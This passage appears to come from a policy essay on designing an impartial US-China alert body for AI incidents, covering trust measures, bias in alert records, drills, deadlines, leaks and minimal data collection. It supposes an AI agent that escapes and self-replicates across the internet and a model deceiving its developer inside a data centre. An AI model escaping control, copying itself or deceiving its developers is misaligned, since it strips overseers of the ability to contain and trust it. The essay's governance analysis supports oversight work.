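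When Beijing eventually announces that the agent is under control, Washington will remember Wuhan and doubt it. The staff could report that sensors in other countries had detected no new copies for 30 hours, long enough for the number of copies to have doubled five times, and that they themselves had not been able to look inside the developer's data centre. They should not repeat Beijing's announcement as their own finding.

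### What each measure leaves unanswered

The measures answer some doubts better than others.

| Measure | Doubt it answers | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | The body set a lower bar for us | Staff still judge whether the facts meet the threshold |
| Mixed teams of analysts | Only our rival's people saw the evidence | Analysts may repeat what their capitals think |
| Findings separate from advice | The alarm is an excuse to slow us down | A true finding can still cost one side its lead |
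| Evidence both sides can test | Someone forged or misread the traces | Trouble inside one company may leave no traces outside |
| Alternative explanation in the alert | Managers suppressed the doubts | Few people read it in an emergency |
| Capped fees and a reserve | The largest payer bought the result | A state that leaves takes its evidence with it |
| Later review of missed and false alarms | The mistakes always hurt us | There may be too few mistakes to show a pattern |

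The last row is a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose that over several years 6 of 20 alerts about American developers prove false, and 2 of 20 about Chinese ones. Washington would call that bias, but even if the staff treated both countries alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. Missed alarms are even harder to count, because the figures will omit any accident that a company successfully hid.

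Reviewers could learn more by running this section's scenario as a drill. They would give two groups of analysts the same technical file, with an American developer's name in one copy and a Chinese developer's in the other, and compare how sure each group was and how long it took to issue the alert. The body could hold dozens of these drills a year and publish the results. Analysts who guessed it was a drill might take more care than usual to be fair, but the results would still be more direct evidence of impartiality than a list of the staff's nationalities.

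### Speed, leaks and rivals' own spies

Balancing American and Chinese views takes time. If the head of the body had to wait 12 hours for analysts from both countries to agree, there would be four times as many copies of the agent by the time the alert went out. The analysts should therefore have a deadline and no veto. They could have one hour to record objections, during which the number of copies would grow by about 12 per cent, and the head would then decide alone.

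Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar rule for technical limits. The head could change them immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days without the council's approval. Faster alerts would mean more false ones, so the staff should label the first notice as unconfirmed and, if it proves wrong, withdraw it as publicly as they issued it.

Shared evidence can leak, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan. The plan's clause protecting whistle-blowers' identities also conflicts with its clause barring the staff from withholding anything from the United States and China. Read literally, the second clause would require the staff to give Beijing the name of a Chinese engineer who had reported a Chinese company. An alert body would do better to share an AI agent's traces equally with both countries but keep its sources' names confidential.

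The alert body should also assume that both countries' intelligence services will read whatever it stores, so it should collect only what it needs. To find an escaped AI agent, governments need its network addresses and pieces of its code, but not its weights or an account of how it got out. Belfield describes a check for data centres that also collects little information, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.

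The most serious objection is that Washington and Beijing may trust only their own sources. This hardly matters when the alert is about an AI agent loose on the internet, because each government can search its own networks once it knows what to look for and act on what it finds, even if it distrusts the body that sent the warning.

Impartiality matters much more when the danger is still inside a developer's data centre. Satellites cannot detect a model deceiving its developer, and a government that learned of it from a spy could not show its rival the proof. The alternatives are to take the developer's word or to let in outsiders whom both governments accept. Burnham's compact would have independent experts check how developers manage their risks, but he did not say in his announcement who would choose them.
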